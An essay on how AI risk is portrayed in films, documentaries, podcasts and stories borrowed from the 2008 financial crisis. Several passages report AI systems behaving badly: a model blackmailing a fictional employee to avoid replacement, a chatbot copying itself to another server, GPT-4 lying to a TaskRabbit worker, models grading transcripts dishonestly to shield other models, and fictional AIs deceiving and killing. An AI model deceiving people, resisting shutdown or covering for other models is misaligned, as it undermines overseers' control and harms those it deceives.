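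In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer called Caleb wins a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, where he has to judge whether a robot called Ava can really think. Ava wants to get out, and Nathan plans to wipe her memory and build a better model, as he has done before. She charms Caleb into reprogramming the locks, kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb trapped. Then she goes to a busy crossroads to watch people, as she had told him she wanted to. Most of the blame falls on Nathan, who works in secret and treats his robots cruelly. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) describes him as a tech billionaire who experiments on machines and on other people.

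Of the four films, Ex Machina is closest to the books. Nathan reveals that the real test was whether Ava could escape, and that he chose Caleb because his emotional profile made him likely to help her. To get out, Ava has to get past Nathan, and she uses Caleb to do it. Her affection for Caleb lasts only as long as she needs him, which is a small version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. She needs neither malice nor consciousness to do any of this. But viewers who decide that she is conscious can reasonably side with her, since Nathan keeps her prisoner and means to erase her. For them, the lesson is to treat AIs more kindly, which would not solve Bostrom's problem.

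In Wally Pfister's *Transcendence* (2014), anti-technology terrorists shoot Will Caster, an AI scientist, with a poisoned bullet, and his wife Evelyn uploads his mind to a computer before he dies. The uploaded Will wants to be with her and to repair the damage people have done to nature, the goal that led her to become a scientist. In a desert town he cures the sick with tiny particles, but he can then take control of their minds. Evelyn joins the FBI and the terrorists in destroying him with a virus that also shuts down the world's technology. The ending suggests that he meant well all along, so frightened people largely caused the catastrophe.

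The love story assumes that the machine is conscious and really is Will, though his best friend doubts it. The conflict, however, is about goals. Will pursues something Evelyn wanted, but by means she would never have accepted, much like the machines in *Human Compatible*. For two years he does mostly good, and nobody can tell whether he is loyal or biding his time. Russell called some of the film's technical details "a non-starter" but thought its premise, superhuman AI, quite possible. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, appears briefly as himself in a conference audience.

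In Joss Whedon's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark and the scientist Bruce Banner find an AI inside an alien sceptre and secretly use it to finish Ultron, a program for defending the Earth. Ultron concludes that saving the planet requires getting rid of humanity, and tries to do so by dropping a city on the Earth. Stark is to blame because he specified the objective badly, since a world without people would be peaceful. But Whedon soon turns Ultron into a resentful son who jokes and gloats, and from then on his malice drives the plot. The heroes win with the help of Vision, a second AI that Stark and Banner also start building in secret, which weakens the film's warning about secrecy.

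*Age of Ultron* took about $1.4 billion at the box office, more than seven times as much as the other three films combined. Ticket sales are a rough guide to audience size, but Ultron, the most malicious of the four machines, clearly had the largest audience.

### How often AI is the villain

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* reports the largest count of AI in films. It used a trained model to sort more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or a foe. The share of mainstream films with AI rose in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, reaching nearly 15% in the 2020s. When AI appears, it is a villain about half the time, and that proportion has stayed roughly constant for seventy years. The article gives no error rate for the model and counts every film equally, regardless of how many people watched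 it.

Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed a much smaller sample, 34 popular films and franchises about social robots, and got a similar result. The robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent, and the sociable ones were slightly more common. People mostly related to them as friends or enemies. Limiting the sample to social robots probably overrepresents friendly machines, because it leaves out villains that exist only as software.

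The label "villain" also hides the distinction that matters most to Bostrom and Russell, between an AI that is malicious and one that does harm because of the instructions it was given. A University of Edinburgh table of film AIs calls the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) malevolent, but attributes his attacks on the crew to conflicting instructions. A count of villains groups HAL with Ultron, although HAL's case is mainly a warning about how people give orders.

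Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in science fiction, compared the lessons of AI films and television shows with the recommendations in several published manifestos on AI. According to his website, Sci-fi Interfaces (2018), 22 of the recommendations appeared on screen and 27 did not. His sample leans heavily towards the United States. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) counts 120 titles at that stage of the project, 103 of them at least partly American, even though India makes nearly three times as many films as the United States.

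Film-makers also tend to make AI look or sound human. Samantha in *Her* has Scarlett Johansson's voice, Ava in *Ex Machina* has a woman's face, and Will in *Transcendence* still looks like Johnny Depp after his mind is uploaded. Baker quotes Bostrom's 2003 warning that anthropomorphizing superintelligence is "a most fecund source of misconceptions". A viewer who learns to look for anger or cruelty in an AI might be reassured when a dangerous system shows neither.

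### Who speaks in the documentaries

A documentary-maker frames AI risk by deciding who speaks first, who gets challenged and who has the last word, rather than by inventing a machine's motives. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) relies mostly on scientists and entrepreneurs, including Russell, Tegmark and Musk. They discuss driverless cars, robot surgeons, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and the manipulation of voters as well as superintelligence, so the film covers more kinds of danger than any of the books. In its best-known warning, Musk says that a human dictator eventually dies but an AI dictator could be immortal. Musk, one of the film's main speakers, had AI projects of his own. He also paid for the film to stream free for a weekend in April 2018, which influenced how many people saw it.

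*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, has a more personal plot. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. His team spoke to about 140 people in advance and he interviewed more than 40, according to *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026). *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) divides the interviews into four groups.

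1. People who expect catastrophe speak first. Yudkowsky is among them, and Fortune (2026) reports that he advises against having any more children.
2. Roher's wife tells him that she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to enthusiasts. One is the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.
3. He then looks for people who can help him find a way between these extremes, although many of the clips come from interviews that the audience has already seen.
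4. Having concluded that the heads of AI companies hold the power, he questions Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for safer technology, speaks last. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* notes that the film closes with his call to action and a code that viewers can scan to reach a website. In this order, whoever speaks after the two extremes sounds moderate, and the executives appear after the audience has spent most of the film hearing how powerful their products will be.

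Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) began after OpenAI invited her and other artists to test Sora, its video generator. She was horrified by its racist and sexist output and by the company's lack of interest in the problem. She interviewed about three dozen experts from many fields and used archive film to trace AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, to the founders of statistics and their interest in eugenics. She also covers environmental damage and the poor treatment of workers behind AI products. She presents AI's harms as already happening and blames them on old prejudices and present-day companies.

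Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) features AI's founders, many of whom have changed their minds about it. It opens with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped invent the methods behind today's systems and now sees warning people as his main mission. Weitzman (2026), reviewing the film for TheWrap, found the founders possibly more frightening than the technology. Inventors who repent are persuasive because they seem to be speaking against their own interest, but they are also likely to believe that what they invented is extremely important.

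### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, gave interviews for both Roher's *The AI Doc* and Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*. She and Decca Muldowney praise Veatch's film and accuse Roher's of spreading hype "of the doomer-booster variety", meaning that people who predict extinction and people who promise paradise both believe in a hugely powerful technology that does not exist. They argue that an audience that moves between these two views never has to ask whether the technology will ever exist, and that the film treats very different products as a single thing called AI.

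Muldowney and Bender give examples of claims that nobody in the film challenges. One speaker says that AI can generate pictures "from scratch", although image generators depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Another argues that because language models capture the patterns in language, AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Muldowney and Bender also find it telling that the film impressed the publicity teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as Variety reported.

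Bender has an interest in how much time a film gives to views like hers, but other reviewers noticed similar gaps. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says the film could have used more of Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who connects AI with "techno-fascism" and appears only briefly. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, liked the film but thought it let enthusiasts promise digital tutors and doctors without being asked who could afford them.

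Techdirt's reviewer, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, objects that the film creates a false balance by putting Yudkowsky next to a leading computer scientist such as Fei-Fei Li, and that viewers never learn how extreme some speakers' proposals are. She adds that Harris appears to stand between the camps, although his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

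Her strongest factual complaint concerns an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish, who studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, answers that it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Ladish had a point, since nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but viewers who don't know about the set-up can't judge how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Silverstein, reporting from the premiere, wrote that the AI had blackmailed a CEO because it "feared" replacement.

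Weiss-Blatt's answer to Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns against superintelligence, is weaker. He says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI, and she replies by listing laws that already apply to AI, such as those on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. Most of those laws govern what companies do with AI products, whereas Leahy was talking about building them. She also disputes a warning by the journalist Karen Hao that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Hao did have to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. But Weiss-Blatt's own figure, that data centres use 0.1% of the water in one Arizona county, doesn't rule out shortages in individual towns.

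Roher has never claimed to be a neutral judge. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, he says he made the film because he was frightened and didn't understand what AI was, and he compares it to a "first date" with the subject. He uses "apocaloptimist" to mean someone who refuses to choose between certain doom and unqualified optimism, and who believes public pressure can still change the outcome. At the premiere he called it a film about his family. His account of the film answers the complaint that he should have picked a side, but not the complaint about unchallenged claims, because he could have checked facts despite his fear.

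Several critics accepted his approach. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) calls the film a must-see, and Tallerico values it for starting a conversation without drawing conclusions. He describes a speaker who says that a future AI might regard people as people regard ants, which they leave alone until they want to build a road. The comparison closely resembles Tegmark's example of the dam and the anthill, so at least part of the film presents the danger as indifference rather than hatred. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026), however, calls it an "unproductive both-sides documentary" that couldn't keep up with its subject.

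The film's origins and marketing make it harder to treat as one man's search for answers. Weiss-Blatt reports that, according to the producers, Harris approached them after ChatGPT came out, and a presentation by his organisation persuaded them to make their next project about AI. They then recruited Roher, who at first refused. When Netflix and other services added the film in September 2026, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) asked supporters to share it with five people and host screenings. The post says hundreds of millions of people can now see the film, a figure for access rather than actual viewers.

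Discussion after a screening can also change the emphasis. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that a panel at Dartmouth College in May 2026 moved the conversation away from hype and towards who benefits from decisions about AI, the question Tallerico had found missing from the film.

### OpenAI as a drama

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* (2026) dramatises the rise of OpenAI. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) describes a cold, sinister film in which Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman as a schemer. The hero is Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, who begins as an ambitious young genius and ends up almost alone in trying to stop what he helped to start. The film presents AI as an extension of the ambition of the people who build it, without their hesitation or compassion.

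The blame in *Artificial* therefore falls on particular living people. *Ex Machina* also condemned a secretive executive, Nathan, but he was fictional, and viewers could decide whom he resembled. Viewers of *Artificial* are judging a real company from scenes that a screenwriter wrote, so they may come away with firm opinions about private conversations that nobody recorded.

The film nearly failed to reach an audience. Amazon MGM Studios backed the $40 million production and then shelved it, which Bogen attributes to Amazon's extensive business ties with OpenAI. Netflix, A24 and Focus Features, the company behind *The AI Doc*, didn't acquire it either. Neon, an American distributor, bought the rights, and the film premiered at the New York Film Festival in autumn 2026. If Bogen is right about Amazon's motive, AI companies can affect which stories about them reach the public without requesting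 any cuts. But studios drop films for many reasons. Universal and Focus, for example, declined to release *Ex Machina* in the United States, and A24 released it instead.

### What podcasts add

Joe Rogan's interview with Musk in September 2018 lasted more than two and a half hours and has had tens of millions of views on YouTube. Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but that it had been futile. He said regulators normally wait until a technology has hurt people, then investigate and argue with the industry, as in the long fight over seat belts. With AI, he thought, that would be too late. His alternative was for people to merge with AI through brain implants, which his company Neuralink was developing. Much of the press coverage was about Musk smoking marijuana during the recording, so people who only read about the interview may have learned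 nothing about AI from it.

Sam Harris, a writer and neuroscientist (no relation to Tristan Harris), interviewed Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on his podcast between 2016 and 2019. His 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky covered why an intelligent machine would not automatically have good goals, and how it might persuade people to let it out of confinement. The conversation lasted about two hours, whereas the equivalent argument in *Age of Ultron* takes a few lines. Harris already agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said, but he could still ask him to explain any step that seemed doubtful.

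*The End of the World with Josh Clark* (2018) was closer to a radio documentary. Clark, known for the podcast *Stuff You Should Know*, made a scripted series about threats to human survival, including AI, biotechnology and physics experiments. It presented AI as a rare but terrible risk, like a pandemic, with no robot or villain involved.

More recently, campaigners on both sides have used podcasts. The producers of *The AI Doc* told Tristan Harris the story of the film's origin on his organisation's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. Muldowney and Bender published their criticism in the newsletter of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that has mocked exaggerated claims about AI since 2022, and they recommend its episodes on AI art and environmental impact.

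Long, informal conversation also makes people franker. Reviewers complained that Roher was too gentle with the executives in his film, but on the Engadget Podcast in 2026 he called them nerds who became billionaires because they were born at the right time, and said they had no clarity to offer. However, a host who is enjoying an informal conversation rarely stops to check a claim, so a three-hour recording can contain many mistakes.

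No published study appears to have measured how any of these podcasts changed listeners' views of AI. The audience figures are only weak evidence of influence, because a YouTube view may mean three hours of attention or less than a minute, and people who choose a long interview about AI are probably already interested in the subject.

### Do frightening stories advertise AI?

Some critics argue that alarming stories help the companies they seem to accuse. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, a 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, traces one such story, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two American talk shows and in the New York Times. In his version, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-4 model could solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 couldn't, so it hired a human through TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot,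 GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired.

The transcripts show much more human help than Harari describes. Researchers told the model to hire someone and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They operated the website for it and reminded it of its task when it lost track. Harari's account closely follows OpenAI's own safety report, which also leaves most of this out. The Quanta article suggests that OpenAI had a reason to make its product sound frightening, because a machine that can outwit people must be impressive, and calls such stories the best advertising money can't buy. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that companies and commentators use the public's appetite for apocalypse to get attention.

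Harari's story was misleading about who made the plan, but it was right that GPT-4 made up the lie by itself and that the lie worked. The Quanta article argues that a text predictor should produce a plausible excuse like this one, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor eyesight. That explains where the lie came from, but the lie would be just as useful to someone running a fraud.

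The advertising theory fits some storytellers much better than others. AI companies gain when investors and customers think their products are powerful, so the theory can explain why publicity teams approved of *The AI Doc*. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty that would destroy those companies' main business. A claim that helps a company may also still be true. It's uncertain whether fear sells AI at all, since Engadget's reviewer expected that Roher's film might make more people question the value of AI. Nobody debating the theory offers sales figures or surveys, so it remains a guess about motives.

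### Whose fears are these?

Quanta's essay also argues that stories about scheming machines reveal more about people than about language models. According to the essay, people fear a machine that wants something, not one that knows a lot. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that learned it was going to be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The transcripts show that researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that nothing else mattered, and shown it an email explaining that its replacement would not pursue this goal. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Hinton told Quanta that he had relied on a report about Anthropic's Claude 4.

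Hinton defends his conclusion with Omohundro's argument that an intelligent agent needs to survive to do what people asked. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that people don't behave like this. Someone sent for coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks chatbots' fluent language misleads people, since nobody worries that the video generator Sora will fight to stay switched on. She also cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who observed that large corporations already pursue a single goal regardless of the damage, which would make the superintelligent villain a depiction of capitalism.

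Mitchell's errand is nearly the same as the one Russell gives his robot, but they draw opposite lessons. Mitchell treats the way a person runs the errand as evidence about intelligence in general. Russell would answer that people stop at a reasonable point because they care about many other things, and that a machine with one fixed objective might not stop there. Mitchell's comparison with Sora is also less reassuring than it looks, because Sora makes videos and does not carry out plans.

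Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, goes further than Mitchell. He argues that only something with a body that must constantly maintain itself or fall apart can really care about surviving. A living cell has to let food in while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, so things are good or bad for it. A chatbot's continued existence doesn't depend on what it writes. On this account, a program can't work out self-preservation as a subgoal while pursuing another goal. A machine that did care about surviving would also be a poor product, since it might refuse work that put it at risk.

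If Di Paolo is right, today's systems can't feel Ultron's rage or Samantha's love. His argument weakens Bostrom's less, because Bostrom's requires only a system that acts as if it wanted to continue. The Quanta article concludes that we have no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and deceive people to avoid being shut down, unless people tell them to. That is too confident, because Anthropic's models have graded transcripts dishonestly, without being asked, to spare other models punishment. Mitchell is more careful. She says that if people give such systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic even if the machines are only playing a role.

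## What works about financial crises lend to the story of AI

Millions of people lost their homes or jobs in the financial crisis of 2008, but hardly anyone could say how it had happened. Writers and film-makers found ways of explaining it that large audiences enjoyed. People who write about AI have since borrowed both their methods and their plot, although makers of AI films have to invent the disaster.

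### Four accounts of the crash

Alex Blumberg and Adam Davidson made *The Giant Pool of Money* for the American radio show *This American Life* in May 2008, four months before the bank Lehman Brothers failed. The pool was about $70 trillion that pension funds, insurers and central banks around the world wanted to invest safely. American government bonds paid very little, so investors bought bonds made from American mortgages instead. Blumberg and Davidson interviewed somebody at each step between the investors and the borrowers. Brokers passed loans to lenders, lenders sold them to Wall Street banks and the banks sold them to investors, so the people who made the loans had little reason to care whether anyone repaid them. Clarence Nathan, who had only unsteady part-time work, borrowed $540,000 and said he wouldn't have lent himself the money.

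Charles Ferguson's documentary *Inside Job* (2010) gives a more political explanation. Banks lobbied for weaker rules, governments obliged, and well-known economists took money from financial firms while assuring the public that the new products were safe. Ferguson questions several of these economists on camera, and some of them get angry.

J. C. Chandor's *Margin Call* (2011) is a fictional film that covers about 24 hours at an investment bank. A young analyst finishes a calculation started by his boss, whom the bank has just fired, and discovers that a modest fall in prices would wipe out the firm. He explains this to increasingly senior people, each of whom understands the products less than the last. The chief executive then orders his traders to sell all of these products the next morning, before the customers find out that they are nearly worthless.

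Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) follows the few investors who bet against the mortgage market and made fortunes when it collapsed. According to Fortune (2015), Lewis wrote in an afterword that he regretted not being able to make the story a comedy. Adam McKay, who had directed *Anchorman*, largely made it one in his 2015 film adaptation.

### How *The Big Short* explains a CDO

The film centres on a product called the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. To make one, a bank first pooled thousands of mortgages into a bond and divided the bond into slices. Homeowners' payments went to the top slice first, and the bottom slices took the first losses. Few investors wanted the lower slices, so banks pooled those from many bonds and divided the new pool into slices too. Rating agencies then gave most of the new slices their highest grade, triple-A.

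McKay interrupts the story so that the chef Anthony Bourdain can explain this in a restaurant kitchen. Bourdain chops up halibut that he failed to sell fresh and puts it in a seafood stew, which he can sell as a new dish. In another scene, a banker builds a tower of Jenga blocks labeled with credit ratings and pulls out the lower ones until the tower falls.

The stew analogy explains well how bad debt was disguised, but not why intelligent people believed the ratings. Pooling risky loans sometimes makes them safer, unlike mixing bad fish. Suppose a CDO contains 100 slices, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its top investors lose money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,200. If all the slices depend on house prices and fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. The ratings relied on an assumption much closer to the first case, and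 then house prices fell across the country.

The Jenga tower comes closer to illustrating that error, because the blocks depend on one another. The economist Amine Ouazad, in INSEAD Knowledge's *What “The Big Short” Gets Right—and Wrong*, praises McKay for showing that pooling fails when one shock hits every loan, and for putting the textbook definition of a CDO on screen.

McKay also puts each explanation just before the viewer needs it. Bourdain explains CDOs by making stew, and then the film's main sceptic, whom McKay based on the hedge fund manager Steve Eisman, has dinner with a man who manages them. By then, viewers know enough to follow why the conversation alarms the sceptic. *The Ultimate Feel-Furious Movie About Wall Street* (Pressler, 2015) reports that the real dinner took place in a Las Vegas restaurant in January 2007, and that the CDO manager's ignorance of how bad the loans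 were persuaded Eisman to increase his bet.

There is very little evidence about how much economics viewers learned. Chan (2017), in *An Analysis of the Educational Potential of The Big Short*, tested some viewers and reported that they learned about the housing bubble and several economic concepts. Chan was in the last year of high school, and the abstract doesn't mention a comparison group or give the number of participants or their scores. Miller (2016), an AI researcher, admitted in a piece also titled *The Big Short* to being "still hazy" on how betting against a share works, after watching the film and listening to about 30 episodes of *Planet Money*, the podcast that grew out of *The Giant Pool of Money*.

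Danny Moses, a trader portrayed in Adam McKay's *The Big Short*, thought viewers could follow the film's tone without knowing what a CDO was. If he is right, many viewers came away with a firm judgement about banks but only a vague idea of what the banks had done. An AI documentary that copied McKay's technique might have the same result.

### The plot and the people who apply it to AI

All four works tell a similar story, though *The Giant Pool of Money* came out before the worst of the collapse and *Margin Call* hardly mentions regulators. Writers on AI can find a counterpart for each part of that story.

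| Part of the plot | In 2008 | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| A system few people understand | Bonds made from slices of other bonds | Models whose own makers can't fully explain their answers |
| Rewards for ignoring danger | Fees for every loan, whether or not anyone repays it | Money and prestige for whoever releases the next model first |
| A few people who see it coming | Investors who read the loan documents | Researchers who resign or campaign |
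| Regulators who fail | Officials who trust the banks | Legislators who leave safety to the companies |
| Sudden collapse | The failures of autumn 2008 | Loss of control, mass unemployment or a market crash |

Some of the people who told the story of 2008 have applied it to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Lewis complained at a podcast recording that AI executives cheerfully say their product might kill everyone, yet nobody seems to do anything about it. He worried more about their prediction that AI would soon do everything better than people, because mass unemployment would make people angry. He also compared the boom in AI shares to the dotcom bubble of the 1990s, when investors assumed that a world-changing technology would also make them rich.

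*Charles Ferguson worries that our policymaking infrastructure is incapable*, from February 2026, makes nearly the same case against economists as *Inside Job*. Ferguson recalls that Glenn Hubbard, then dean of Columbia Business School, co-wrote an article in 2004 with Goldman Sachs's chief economist arguing that unregulated derivatives made finance safer. He says economists now underestimate AI because their models assume that markets adjust smoothly. He thinks technologists are naive too, but he praises Anthropic's Dario Amodei for honesty about the dangers. Ferguson discloses that he has invested in many AI start-ups and in six AI funds. Disclosing this is better than the silence he criticised in 2010, but these investments are the kind of financial interest that *Inside Job* taught viewers to distrust.

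Michael Burry, whom Christian Bale plays in *The Big Short*, has become a character in the AI story too. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Burry, Clark and colleagues debated whether investors were wasting trillions of dollars, and the introduction called Burry "the man who predicted the 2008 crash". Moore, in *Does Big Short investor Michael Burry know something we don't about AI?*, proposes the AI bubble as the subject of a sequel to the film. The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow also expects a crash. After he gave a lecture at Cornell, a student asked whether he was saying that a third of the stock market depended on seven AI companies that could never make a profit, and that the bubble would bring down the economy when it burst. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, answered yes. His answer was too strong, because the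 seven companies people usually mean include the chipmaker Nvidia, which was already very profitable.

McKay's later film *Don't Look Up* (2021) keeps the ignored experts and replaces the mortgage market with a comet. In Shapira's *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, the host of a podcast about AI doom compares himself to the film's scientists while talking to David Sirota, who came up with its story. Sirota agrees that superintelligence deserves attention and says attempts to stop governments regulating AI make him feel he is living inside the film. But he says he is not a doomer, and he suspects that companies exaggerate how many jobs AI will replace to impress investors.

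These four people use the same plot for very different dangers. Doctorow and Burry warn that AI will disappoint its investors, Ferguson warns that economists underestimate it, and Shapira warns that it could kill everyone. The plot makes each of them sound like Burry predicting the housing crash in 2006, whatever the evidence for his warning.

### How well the comparison holds

The theme of competition carries over best to AI. In *The Big Short*, an employee of a rating agency admits that if she refused a bank a triple-A rating, the bank would go to her competitor. AI companies give much the same reason for not slowing down. One viewer of a 2026 AI documentary, writing in New York Cartoons, concluded that the villain was "the corporate race to build it", not the algorithm. In both industries, decisions that are sensible for each company can add up to a danger for everyone, and the people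 who take the risk don't bear all of it. A reviewer for Christianity Today who worked on Wall Street in 2005 remembers a veteran saying that the bets on mortgages were more or less gambling, except that a loser at poker can't bring down the world economy.

The idea of contagion also applies to AI, at least for immediate harms. Thousands of companies now build products on the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model can appear in many products at once, much as one fall in house prices hit every slice of a CDO. Contagion is less useful for explaining the scenario in *Superintelligence*, where one AI takes over and nothing has to spread from company to company.

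The comparison is weaker on opacity. CDOs were complicated, but they were built from ordinary mortgages that a determined outsider could check. Burry read the loan documents. Eisman's team went to Florida and met brokers who boasted of lending to people with no income, job or assets. A sceptic can't check a large AI model in this way, because it consists of billions of numbers that even its makers can't read as reasons. Researchers can test how it behaves, but Bostrom's treacherous turn suggests that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model than missing proof of income is about a loan.

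The outsiders in *The Big Short* could also prove they were right. They bought contracts that paid out if mortgages failed, and they eventually collected. Nobody can make a similar bet on extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. People who fear extinction have to persuade others by argument before it happens.

Hindsight makes this problem worse. The audience of *The Big Short* knows from the first scene that the outsiders are right, and a writer who casts Yudkowsky or Burry in the same role gives readers some of that certainty about his predictions. Nobody makes films about people who predict crashes that never come. In January 2023, Burry told his followers to sell their shares, and two months later he admitted that he had been wrong.

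Finally, financial crashes have precedents and recoveries. In 2008 officials could study the 1930s, and central banks had tools that partly worked. The recovery was slow and uneven, and a review for the BFI pointed out that the trouble had moved from American housing to Greece, Cyprus and Portugal. But people could still learn from the crash and change the rules. Human extinction has no precedent, which makes its probability very hard to estimate, and nobody would be left to make reforms. The comparison therefore suits lost jobs and a stock market bubble much better than existential risk from AI. A viewer who takes 2008 as a guide might even feel reassured, because the world survived that crisis.

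### What economists thought was missing

Greg Ip, an economics commentator at The Wall Street Journal, told McKay that his film was too moralistic. At the event described in Brookings' *Director Adam McKay and economics experts*, Ip argued that stupidity explained more of the crisis than crime did, because many of the people closest to the mortgage market lost the most money. The example of the 100 slices partly supports him, since an honest analyst who assumed independence would have reached the wrong answer. McKay could reply that banks had good reasons not to examine the assumption.

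Writers and filmmakers face the same choice with AI, between blaming villains and explaining honest mistakes. In the central argument of *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, catastrophe doesn't require criminals, only people who specify a goal badly and don't notice in time. A film with a greedy executive is easier to follow, but viewers may conclude that honest executives would make AI safe.

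Ouazad also wrote that no regulator appears in the film, which is nearly true, though a brief scene shows a Securities and Exchange Commission employee looking for a job at a bank. He complained that the film leaves out the rules that encouraged the boom. International standards let banks hold less capital against securities made from pooled loans, which gave them a reason to create more. He also thought the film was wrong to separate blind insiders from clear-sighted outsiders, because Goldman Sachs reportedly bet against mortgages while still selling them to clients.

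This last point matters even more for AI, where many of the people warning about it, such as Hinton, Altman and Amodei, are insiders. A writer telling a story about lonely outsiders has to leave them out or decide whether they are being honest or advertising.

The sharpest argument at Brookings was about the film's ending. David Wessel, who runs Brookings's centre on fiscal and monetary policy, said it makes viewers think nobody did anything after the crash. In fact, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 and created an agency to protect borrowers. McKay stood by the ending because the big banks had kept growing and, in his view, still controlled the government. Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, agreed that banks still had reasons to take too much risk but thought the system had become much safer.

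Both could be right about banks, but an ending like McKay's leaves an audience with little to do except be angry. Works about AI that describe a world without rules have a similar problem, because viewers who never hear about the laws Weiss-Blatt listed can't judge whether to strengthen them or start again.

### Novels, traders and mathematicians

A few works combine the two subjects. In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011), a physicist in Geneva builds a hedge fund around a program called VIXAL-4, which searches the news for signs of fear and bets on how frightened investors will behave. The program soon starts buying things and hiring people in its creator's name, and Harris hints that it has learned to cause the panics it profits from. The physicist tries to destroy it by burning its computers, but it has already moved elsewhere. The novel was published three years before *Superintelligence*,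 and its plot already involves a machine that does what its owner asked and protects itself in order to keep doing it.

Harris sets his climax on 6 May 2010, when American share prices really did plunge and largely recover within about half an hour. The official investigation described a much simpler program than VIXAL-4. An investment company had set it to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As alarmed traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Because the program had no goals of its own and was only following a badly chosen instruction, the real event illustrates Russell's argument better than the more exciting novel does.

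Lewis returned to finance with *Flash Boys* (2014), about firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second. Brad Katsuyama, a trader at a Canadian bank, notices that shares on his screen disappear when he tries to buy them. His order reaches one exchange slightly before the others, and fast traders who spot it there get to the remaining exchanges first and raise the price. Katsuyama eventually opens an exchange that runs every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second and removes the fast traders' advantage. The programs in this story have no minds, and the remedy is an engineering change that ordinary people could understand.

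O'Neil's comparison between the 2008 crisis and AI comes from experience. She joined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 2007, saw how bankers had used mathematics to make bad loans look safe, and later recognised the same misuse in the scoring systems she describes in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Her comparison is stronger than most because she applies it to immediate harms, where the mistakes of an opaque product hurt people other than its seller.

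Film companies have also noticed the resemblance. TheWrap's *Fifth Season, Makeready Acquire AI Spec Script ‘Alignment’ in 7-Figure Deal* reports that the two companies bought a script about an AI model that manipulates global markets and stirs up international conflict, while a board member and an engineer try to convince colleagues who care only about profit. The announcement compared it to *Margin Call*. The companies paid $1.25 million, rising to $3 million if they make the film. According to Film Stories' *Alignment*, Joe Wright will direct, and most of the story seems to take place in offices.

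### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

The most influential story about an AI crash so far is Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), an essay in the form of a memo from the future. According to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, James van Geelen, who runs Citrini, a small investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. The essay came out on 22 February 2026 but looks back from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. In this future AI works extremely well, and the damage spreads in four steps.

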